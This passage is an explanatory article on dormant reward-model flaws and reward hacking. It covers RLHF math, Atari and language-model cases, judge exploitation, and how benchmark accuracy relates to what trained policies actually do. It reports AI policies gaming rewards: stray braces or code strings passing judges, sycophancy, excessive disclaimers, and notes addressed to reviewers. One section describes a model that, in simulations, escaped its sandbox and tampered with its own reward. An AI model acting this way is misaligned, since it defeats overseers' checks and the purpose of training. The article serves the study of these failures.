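# Reward model flaws that surface only when a policy's exploration reaches them

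## What is a dormant reward model flaw?

A reward model is a learned model that scores an AI system's output for a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. The reward model's score stands in for human judgement or a true check of the answer. Every reward model makes mistakes. Many show quickly because they concern outputs the system often produces. A dormant flaw is a mistake about outputs the system almost never produces before training. It has no visible effect at first and may never have one. But if the system happens to produce those outputs during training, the reward reinforces them, and they can displace all its other outputs.

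### Training a reward model, and training against it

The policy is the system being trained, usually a language model. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. The starting policy is the policy before reinforcement learning begins. It has usually already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers.

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, and writing ideal answers by hand is slow. Developers collect comparisons instead, because comparing two answers is often much easier (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the standard set-up, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows, developers draw two outputs for the same prompt from the starting policy, and an annotator picks the better one. According to Lambert's textbook,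 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), annotators for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became the standard, ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts.

The reward model itself is typically a language model in which developers have swapped the last layer for one that outputs a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning a comparison. For a prompt x, a preferred output y₁ and a rejected output y₂, the loss is

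loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training lowers this loss by pushing the preferred output's score above the other's. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the loss depends only on the difference between scores. A gap of 1 point corresponds to a predicted chance of about 73% that annotators would choose the higher-scoring output.

Developers then train the policy, usually with the reward model frozen because new comparisons are costly. The policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make outputs with above-average scores more probable. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and gives each output an "advantage" equal to its score minus the group's mean, divided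 by the group's standard deviation. Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable, and the others become less probable.

Outputs are on-policy if they come from the policy being trained, and off-policy if they come from any other source, such as an older version of the policy, another model, or a human writer. The annotators compared outputs from the starting policy, so those outputs become increasingly off-policy as training continues.

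Some rewards come from judges or verifiers instead of annotators. A judge is a language model that grades outputs by following a prompt, often with a written rubric. A verifier decides whether an answer matches a reference answer. It may be a fixed rule that compares final numbers, or a language model, which is better at matching results written in different ways. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat trained reward models, rule-based checks and judges together as proxy rewards. This grouping makes sense for studying dormant flaws because the policy receives only scores from each of them.

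The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The gold reward is the quality that the proxy stands for. If developers could easily measure the gold reward on every output, they would train on it, so in practice it mostly goes unmeasured. Experimenters therefore choose a trusted check to serve as the gold reward and keep it out of the policy's training. Gao and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in place of human annotators. For mathematics problems, a rule that compares the final answer with the known solution is enough.

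### The definition

An error in a reward model is a dormant flaw when the proxy reward for some outputs differs from their gold reward, the starting policy rarely produces those outputs, and their proxy reward is higher than the average for the policy's current outputs.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. One of their judges wrongly accepts a lone opening brace, "{", as a correct answer on 63% of 471 test problems. But the policy rarely gave such answers before training. It answered 21,845 problems eight times each, and only 19 of the 174,760 responses (about 1 in 9,200) fell into any of 14 patterns of this sort, which include stray symbols, gibberish and stock openers such as "Thought process:".

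Answering with a brace would raise the policy's reward only on some problems. On hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight tries, its accuracy was 16.6%. The judge accepts the brace 63% of the time, so the brace would get a much higher reward there than the policy's usual attempts, assuming the judge scores ordinary answers about right, as its measured accuracy of 98% suggests. On easier problems the policy was right 76.1% of the time, so switching to braces would lower its reward. The same error therefore meets the definition only on the hard problems. Even there, the policy may not learn to exploit it. In one training run against this judge, the 14 patterns turned up 5 times in 76,800 responses, and the policy never began to exploit them.

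The definition includes rarity and payoff because of how training changes an output's probability. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified policy trained by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. An output's effect on its own probability is proportional to that probability multiplied by the output's advantage. An improbable output therefore has almost no effect, and an output that scores below the current average lowers its own probability. The researchers call errors on either kind of output "benign".

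They prove a stronger result for improbable outputs. If the proxy and gold rewards disagree only on a set of outputs with small enough starting probability, training on either reward leads to nearly the same policy up to a chosen time T. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially as T grows, so the guarantee eventually runs out for outputs of any given rarity, and making them ten times rarer extends it by only a fixed amount of time. The theorem covers only a single prompt and exact gradients, and trouble does not necessarily follow when the guarantee ends. Still, it shows how an error that is harmless in a short run may be only dormant in a longer one.

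A dormant flaw has no visible effect on training until the policy produces an output that triggers it. At 256 outputs per training step, the batch size that Lyu and colleagues used, an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once in 39 steps. Until then, the run looks the same as it would with a flawless reward model. By contrast, a reward model that overrates long answers can have a visible effect from the first update. Any starting policy gives some longer and some shorter answers, so the first batch contains both, the longer ones score higher, and average length can start to climb. The annotators' comparisons also contain plenty of long answers from which to correct the error before training the policy.

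### The optimum under a KL penalty

The usual precaution against reward model errors is to keep the policy close to where it started. KL divergence measures how far it has moved: take the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability now and its probability under the starting policy, and average this over the policy's current outputs. A KL penalty subtracts that quantity, multiplied by a constant β, from the reward. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting policy, training maximises

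average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

A large β holds the policy near its starting point, and a small β gives it more freedom to chase reward. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which Liu and colleagues write out:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. π* is the optimum because the objective for one prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π*. Each output's new probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / β).

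Suppose a flawed output has a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 and scores 1 point above all other outputs, which are tied. At β = 0.2, its weight grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its share of the policy's outputs becomes about 1.5%. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the share becomes about 69%. The reward model is the same in both cases, so inspecting it alone would not reveal whether the flawed output would remain a small share of the policy's outputs or become the majority.

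| β | Factor exp(1/β) | New share, from 1 in 10,000 | New share, from 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | more than 99.9% | 99.8% |

The error in this example is modest. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 1-point gap predicts that annotators would prefer the flawed output in only 73% of comparisons. But the reward is exponentiated, while the starting probability is only a multiplier, so a small enough β lets the flawed output dominate from any starting probability above zero. The output that starts at 1 in 10,000 makes up the majority once β falls below roughly 0.11. The effect depends on the ratio of the gap to β, so a 2-point gap at β = 0.2 has the same effect as a 1-point gap at β = 0.1.

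Two simplifications make the example look worse than many real cases. First, it ignores that good answers may also score a point above the rest. Their weight would then grow by the same factor, and the flawed output would stay as rare relative to them as it was at the start. Second, the formula gives the policy that training would eventually reach, not how fast a flaw spreads once the policy has found it. A real run learns from a finite number of samples and may stop long before reaching that policy.

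Many runs, however, have no KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, and that some recent recipes have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Lyu and colleagues also trained without one. As β goes to zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs, however rare they were initially. Without the penalty, a flaw stays dormant only while sampling misses it or finds it too rarely for reinforcement to have a lasting effect.

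### Where the idea comes from

The worry predates the large-scale use of reward models on language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, discussed reward hacking, which means collecting reward in ways that defeat its purpose. The paper listed learned rewards as one cause, because a reward function over a space with very many dimensions may be open to exploitation if its values are pathologically high along just one. It also described proxies that work until something optimises them hard. A cleaning robot's use of bleach may track how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain. One remedy the paper considered was to train the reward function in advance and then freeze it, which would keep the agent from influencing it but would also mean that nobody could then improve it.

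In the same year, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets, and on average scored 20% more than human players without finishing the race. The game's designers had written that score by hand, but the post added that neural networks used to work out a reward could contain "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

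In both texts the trouble lies mainly in the shape of the reward function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) tied it more closely to the policy. The paper notes that machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs that resemble their training data. But a reward model should also be accurate off-policy, on states the agent has never visited, so that it can steer the agent towards good behaviour and away from bad behaviour before the agent has tried either. Leike and colleagues knew of no principled way to achieve this. Feedback on what the agent does comes only after the outcome, and a frozen reward model receives no further feedback at all. The paper cites Atari experiments in which agents had learned to exploit a frozen reward model.

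## Where has this happened in practice?

Published accounts rarely report how often the starting policy produced the outputs that training later exploited. Without that number, it is hard to tell a dormant flaw from an ordinary bias that shapes training from the first update, and several well-known cases look at least partly like ordinary bias. In other cases, the fault may be a loophole in the training environment, meaning the task, tools and scoring code that developers build around the policy, rather than a flaw in a learned reward model.

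### Frozen reward models in Atari games

The Atari experiments that Leike and colleagues cited remain the cleanest demonstration. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games while hiding the score from them. An annotator compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long. A reward model learned from these comparisons, the agent trained on the model's output, and the cycle repeated with clips of the agent's latest play. In most runs, a program replaced the annotator and preferred the clip that earned more reward in the game, so human confusion cannot explain the reward model's errors in those runs.

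By the end of training, the reward models looked sound. In most games, learned reward aligned reasonably well with true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In every game but one, agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons outscored agents that only imitated human players.

The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed.

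The reward model was frozen before the new agent started training, so its errors were already there. Yet the same reward model had just helped to train a successful agent. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the difference to the original method's ongoing feedback, which lets the annotator mark down an exploit once it takes up a significant part of the agent's play. They still saw periods under that method when the score fell while predicted reward rose, but exploitation persisted only against frozen models. The first agent's play determined where the reward model was corrected, and a new agent trained from scratch probably reached situations that the first had not. The researchers could detect the failure only because Atari games keep a true score. Their plots show one run per game, and they chose these three games because they are hard to explore.

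### Two early tests on language models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, also made fresh labels part of the method. In each round, people compared summaries from several sources, including the starting policy, human writers and the current policy, whose new behaviour was therefore shown to annotators. The researchers also tested what happens without fresh labels. As they optimised harder against one fixed reward model, people eventually liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted the opposite.

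Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Anthropic's researchers looked for a cheaper way to detect when a policy exploits its reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they split their comparison data in half and trained a separate preference model, their term for a reward model, on each half. They trained policies against one model and used the other only to score the results. If a policy exploited a quirk of the first model, the second should give it a lower score. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores fell below the first's.

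The researchers called these experiments inconclusive because the two models might fail in the same way. This is a serious limitation for dormant flaws, because both halves of the comparison data come from the same pool of outputs. If the pool contains no outputs of a certain kind, neither model is trained on them, and both may overrate them. The test can expose errors that depend on how the comparisons were split, but it is much weaker at exposing errors caused by gaps in the whole pool.

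### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It trained a first version, R1-Zero, with rules alone, which checked whether answers matched, code ran and the output followed the required format. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, DeepSeek avoided neural reward models to prevent reward hacking in large-scale training. For the full R1, it added reward models in a final stage to reward helpfulness and safety, and kept the rules for reasoning tasks. According to the survey, this was feasible only because earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

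*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking of its helpfulness reward model. The policy may learn to write answers that the reward model rates highly but people would not, which can reduce performance on complex reasoning. DeepSeek could detect this decline because it measured reasoning separately from the helpfulness reward. The paper attributes the risk to systematic biases or inaccuracies in the reward model. Such errors need not stay hidden until the policy's exploration reaches them, so the paper mainly shows that policies exploit learned reward models at scale.

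### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

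OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The post does not describe how OpenAI turned ratings into a reward. A learned model presumably predicted the ratings, because reinforcement learning scores newly written answers that no user has yet rated.

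Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the model because of the users' response. That response was a weak check on this reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its A/B test measures, so the test relied partly on the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the problem.

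Agreeing with the user is a common output, so this case does not fit the definition of a dormant flaw well. If OpenAI's assessment is right, the error had little effect earlier because another reward outweighed it, and it surfaced when the balance between rewards changed.

### Why preference training can amplify sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a fixed reward model increases agreement with a user's false belief. They start from the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which weights each output by exp(r/β). For a single prompt, let p be the starting policy's probability of agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, m₀ the same average over its correcting answers, and Z the average over all answers. Then

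change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Agreement rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. Under weak optimisation, with a large β, this depends on whether agreeing answers score higher on average. Under strong optimisation, rare answers with very high scores can dominate m₁ and reverse the result.

Suppose the starting policy agrees half the time and every correcting answer scores 0. Of the agreeing answers, 999 in 1,000 score −0.5 and the remaining one scores 3. Correcting answers therefore score higher on average. At β = 0.5, training lowers agreement from 50% to about 44%. At β = 0.3, it raises agreement to about 96%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are then the kind that scores 3. A dormant flaw can thus affect only rare examples of a common behaviour, and comparing average scores would not reveal it.

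The researchers then tested public reward models on factual questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The bias was therefore in the reward models before any policy trained against them, and comparing the scores directly could reveal it.

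Shapira and colleagues sampled several answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As they drew more samples, sycophancy became more common on prompts where answers endorsing the user's view had scored higher, and rarer on the other prompts. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning.

The researchers trace the bias to the annotators' comparisons. They conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts, so the conjecture would help explain the GPT-4o update, but the researchers have not tested it.

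Other studies differ on how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from this stage of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to measurement. Many studies count how often a model changes its answer when the user objects. That rate depends on both how far the objection moves the model and how strongly the model favored its original answer, and post-training changes the second far more than the first. This criticism does not apply to the reward models' preference for answers that endorse the user's view, which Shapira and colleagues measured directly from the reward scores.

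### A reward for nerdiness that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless error that better fits the idea of a dormant flaw. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

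ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

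OpenAI does not say what produced that reward. A hand-written rule could hardly score playfulness in open-ended text, so the reward probably came from a learned reward model or a judge. The preference for creatures may well have been there from the start, but finding it by OpenAI's method requires outputs that contain creatures and someone who thinks to compare them with other outputs. Ordinary monitoring gave no reason to make that comparison, since no evaluation score fell and no training metric spiked.

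OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs as examples for later supervised training, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. An output that is rare at the start of one run can become common by the start of the next, because the first run's outputs help train the policy that the next run starts from.

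### Three days of training on Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) confirms that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company had noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

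Anthropic traces the notes to training environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer, so the problem lay in those environments and in how the habit spread to other tasks. The caveats could reflect an error in a learned reward model, since a model that scores honesty might easily reward disclaimers as candour. But Anthropic does not say what produced the honesty reward, or how common either habit was at first. It says the checkpoint it returned to came from before the model had learned the behaviour. Anthropic changed the environments before resuming training so that the model would not learn the same habits again.

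Going back three days was possible because someone noticed the problem early. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model, Anthropic did not detect a tendency to hack rewards until late in training. It has since built up an automated review of all its environments before and during runs. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The 10% figure covers environments as a whole, so it is not an error rate for learned reward models.

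To see what unchecked loopholes could lead to, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that policies had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

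### Judges that grade open-ended work

*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports a flaw in a learned judge that appeared when the benchmark's verifier was used as the reward for reinforcement learning. The verifier relies on a language model for the parts of a task that rules cannot check. On search tasks, which call for a single action that writes something, the agent learned to insert strings of increasingly complex code into that action. The code overwhelmed the judge, which then passed answers that should have failed. The developers stopped this by adding a style check to every task.

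They also test the verifier by taking correct sequences of actions and altering them in ways that should or should not change the verdict. These altered sequences are unlikely to include a block of irrelevant code. The agent could reach such an input because it was rewarded for each somewhat stranger string that passed.

In a more systematic study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured a judge's errors before and during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with a rubric of weighted criteria. The judge decided which criteria an answer met. A panel of three stronger models applied the same rubrics, for evaluation only.

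Before training, the researchers compared candidate judges with the panel's majority vote on the starting policy's answers. Every 25 steps during training, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit were rejected by all three panel members.

| Judge used in training | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | Wrongly accepted, share of all criteria | New credits the whole panel rejects |
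|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no trend |

In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the judge wrongly accepted only about a tenth of all criteria, but well over a third of the first gains were false, and later almost two thirds were. Part of the initial difference is to be expected, because criteria that switch from unmet to met tend to be borderline, and judges err more on those. That alone would not explain the rise during training. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

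The damage also showed on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. With the weaker judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even as the training reward kept rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits and found three main causes in similar proportions. Judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer had left unsaid, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. The mixture barely changed during training, and it was nearly the same for both judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors. Training produced more of the errors that had been there from the beginning rather than uncovering rare ones. A follow-up, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026),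 argues that this work does not explain what causes the judges' weaknesses. It plants known biases in judges to study how exploitation starts.

Calling three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal from the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The researchers did only one run per setting, and their panel consists of language models that may share blind spots with the judges.

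A policy can exploit a reward even when the judge is accurate. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they compared the answers without a rubric. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. In the rubrics the researchers analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. The flaw was in the written rubric, so testing how accurately the judge applied it could not have revealed the problem.

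## Why can a reward model test well and still hold large errors?

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of responses held out from its training. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher. Suppose a flaw affects 1 response in 10,000. A test set of 5,000 pairs contains 10,000 responses, so on average it includes one affected response. The chance that it includes none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If it includes one and the reward model ranks that pair wrongly, accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points.

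Nobody would notice the drop in accuracy from one more wrong pair, because a reward model with 90% accuracy already gets 500 of the 5,000 pairs wrong, and random variation in which pairs are tested moves its accuracy by about 0.4 points. Tripling the test set raises the chance of including at least one response that exposes the error to 95%, but a single wrong pair then affects accuracy even less.

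These figures assume that the test responses come from the starting policy. Public benchmarks mostly use responses from other models, which may produce the flawed pattern more often, less often or never. Some errors occur on text very unlike what these models normally write. For example, adversarial searches have found gibberish that top-ranked reward models score highly.

### Low average error and high regret

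Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. They define a reward model's error as the average gap between its reward and the true reward, relative to the range of the true reward. The average runs over a data distribution, which for a language model means the prompts and outputs used to train or test the reward model. Regret measures what a policy loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one:

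regret = (best achievable true reward − policy's true reward) / (best achievable − worst achievable).

Regret ranges from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

If the data distribution gives every possible output some probability, a small enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. How small the error must be depends on the distribution. For any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic distributions under which a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a policy with high regret.

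A reward model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about rare outputs, because they count for little in the average. Suppose that, for a single prompt, the true reward ranges from 0 to 1, the reward model's average error is ε, and the rarest output in the data has probability m. A policy that maximises the learned reward goes wrong only if the reward model overrates the output it picks, underrates the best output, or both. Each of those outputs has a weight of at least m in the average, so the two errors add up to at most ε/m. The regret, which is the reward lost by not picking the best output, is therefore also at most ε/m. If m is 1 in 10,000, guaranteeing regret below 10% requires an average error below 0.00001. A language model can write so many different outputs that the rarest has an extremely small probability, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

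Suppose the worst output has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a reward model scores it just above the best output but scores every other output correctly. The model's average error is about 0.0001, but the policy that maximises its reward always gives the worst output, for a regret of 1.

This worst case shows that a reward model can test well and still be disastrous. It doesn't show that training tends to produce such a model. It also assumes that the policy reaches the optimum, but a finite run may never move far towards a very rare output, as Shang and colleagues' theorem showed.

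Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training includes a KL penalty. The formula for the optimal policy under that penalty lets us estimate how high a bad output must score to dominate. Suppose every ordinary output has a true reward of 1 and the reward model scores it correctly, while one bad output has a true reward of 0. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, a bad output with an initial probability of 1 in 10,000 makes up more than 99% of the optimal policy's outputs if the reward model scores it about 1.4 points above the rest. If its initial probability is 1 in a million, it needs about 1.8 points.

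As an overrated output becomes rarer, the score it needs rises only logarithmically, while its weight in the average error falls in proportion. Measured on the starting policy's outputs, the average error is about 0.00024 in the first case and 0.000003 in the second. With β raised to 1, the required leads grow to about 14 and 18 points. A strong penalty therefore protects against modest errors, but large ones can still exist when the average error is low.

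### What benchmark accuracy predicts

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) examined how often this mismatch occurs in practice. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold reward for the other nine. They then optimised a policy against every model and calculated how much of the improvement available from the gold reward each policy had achieved.

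The experiments used best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a KL penalty. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used public benchmark, and the result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

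Accuracy would be a better guide if a reward model's errors were evenly spread. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, accuracy would determine how much of any gain is real. At 75% accuracy, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of gold reward on average. Wen and colleagues found outliers that this model does not explain. Under heavy optimisation, the gold score hardly fell with one gold reward model but fell under nearly every proxy with another. Their experiment probably makes accuracy look like a better guide than it is, because randomly flipped labels do not concentrate errors on a kind of output that the comparisons lack.

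Testing the reward model on the policy's own responses did not consistently improve the correlation, which rose slightly for PPO, to 0.65, and fell for best-of-N, to 0.64. Such a test still uses the starting policy's typical responses, but training changes which responses are typical.

The gap between the two methods was much wider in the work of Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark that mostly asks a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. The researchers also ran PPO with 17 reward models, from a starting policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Four of the 17 show how little the benchmark could reveal about PPO:

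| Model from which the reward model was built | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, the starting policy | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, other training settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, flipped preference labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 samples, yet it barely improved the policy. A reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark improved the policy by about 6 points. Very low benchmark scores did predict poor policies, but differences between about 50 and 69 had almost no effect as long as the reward model matched the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results among the top scorers to mismatches, in which the reward model was built from a different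 model than the policy or trained on different prompts. The results do not show whether the policies exploited errors in the reward models or simply learned little.

Best-of-16 is a weak test for dormant flaws. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears among 16 samples for only about 1 prompt in 600, but reinforcement learning can make the same response common.

How the test pairs are built matters too. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 designs for a mathematics test, using 14 reward models, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. For each reward model, they measured how far proxy and gold reward diverged as best-of-N sampling grew to 1,024 samples per problem. They then calculated how much of the variation in this divergence each test explained.

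RewardBench's mathematics format, which sets human-written correct solutions against wrong ones from a raw version of GPT-4, explained only 1–3%. One likely reason is that a reward model could do well by preferring short answers, since the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407. The best design explained 84–94%. It used three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models, and gave credit only if every correct solution outscored every incorrect one.

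Still, the designs that tracked the divergence most closely did not best predict PPO results. The divergence also barely reflects very rare outputs, because with 1,024 samples, a 1-in-10,000 response appears on only about a tenth of the problems.

A reward model can also rank a pair correctly for a bad reason. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judges whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. They trained the same policy against each judge, and reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving on separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following when trained with one judge, but its performance collapsed with the other.

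The researchers then compared the judges' written reasons with reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59% of the correct verdicts from the judge behind the collapse had reasons that did not match the reference, against 40% for the other judge. In their example, a judge rightly prefers a comforting reply to a cold one, but only because the comforting reply has bullet points. The verdict counts as correct in the test, but a policy could earn the same credit by adding bullet points to a cold reply. The evidence for this explanation is thin because the training comparison covers only two judges, and one language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and decided which reasons matched them.

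Accuracy is still useful. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared reward model tests with human preferences for the trained policies, and accuracy was the best single predictor of those preferences. A reward model's scores in its weaker domains tended to predict them better than its average score, which the paper explains by noting that a policy can exploit any weak domain. Other researchers have proposed weighting each ranking error by the harm it could do in training. Both approaches can detect a flaw only if the test includes examples of it.

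### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

An aggregate score can hide a flaw even in common outputs. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies against Robometer, a reward model that takes eight video frames and a written instruction and estimates the probability that the robot has done the task. In their main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open.

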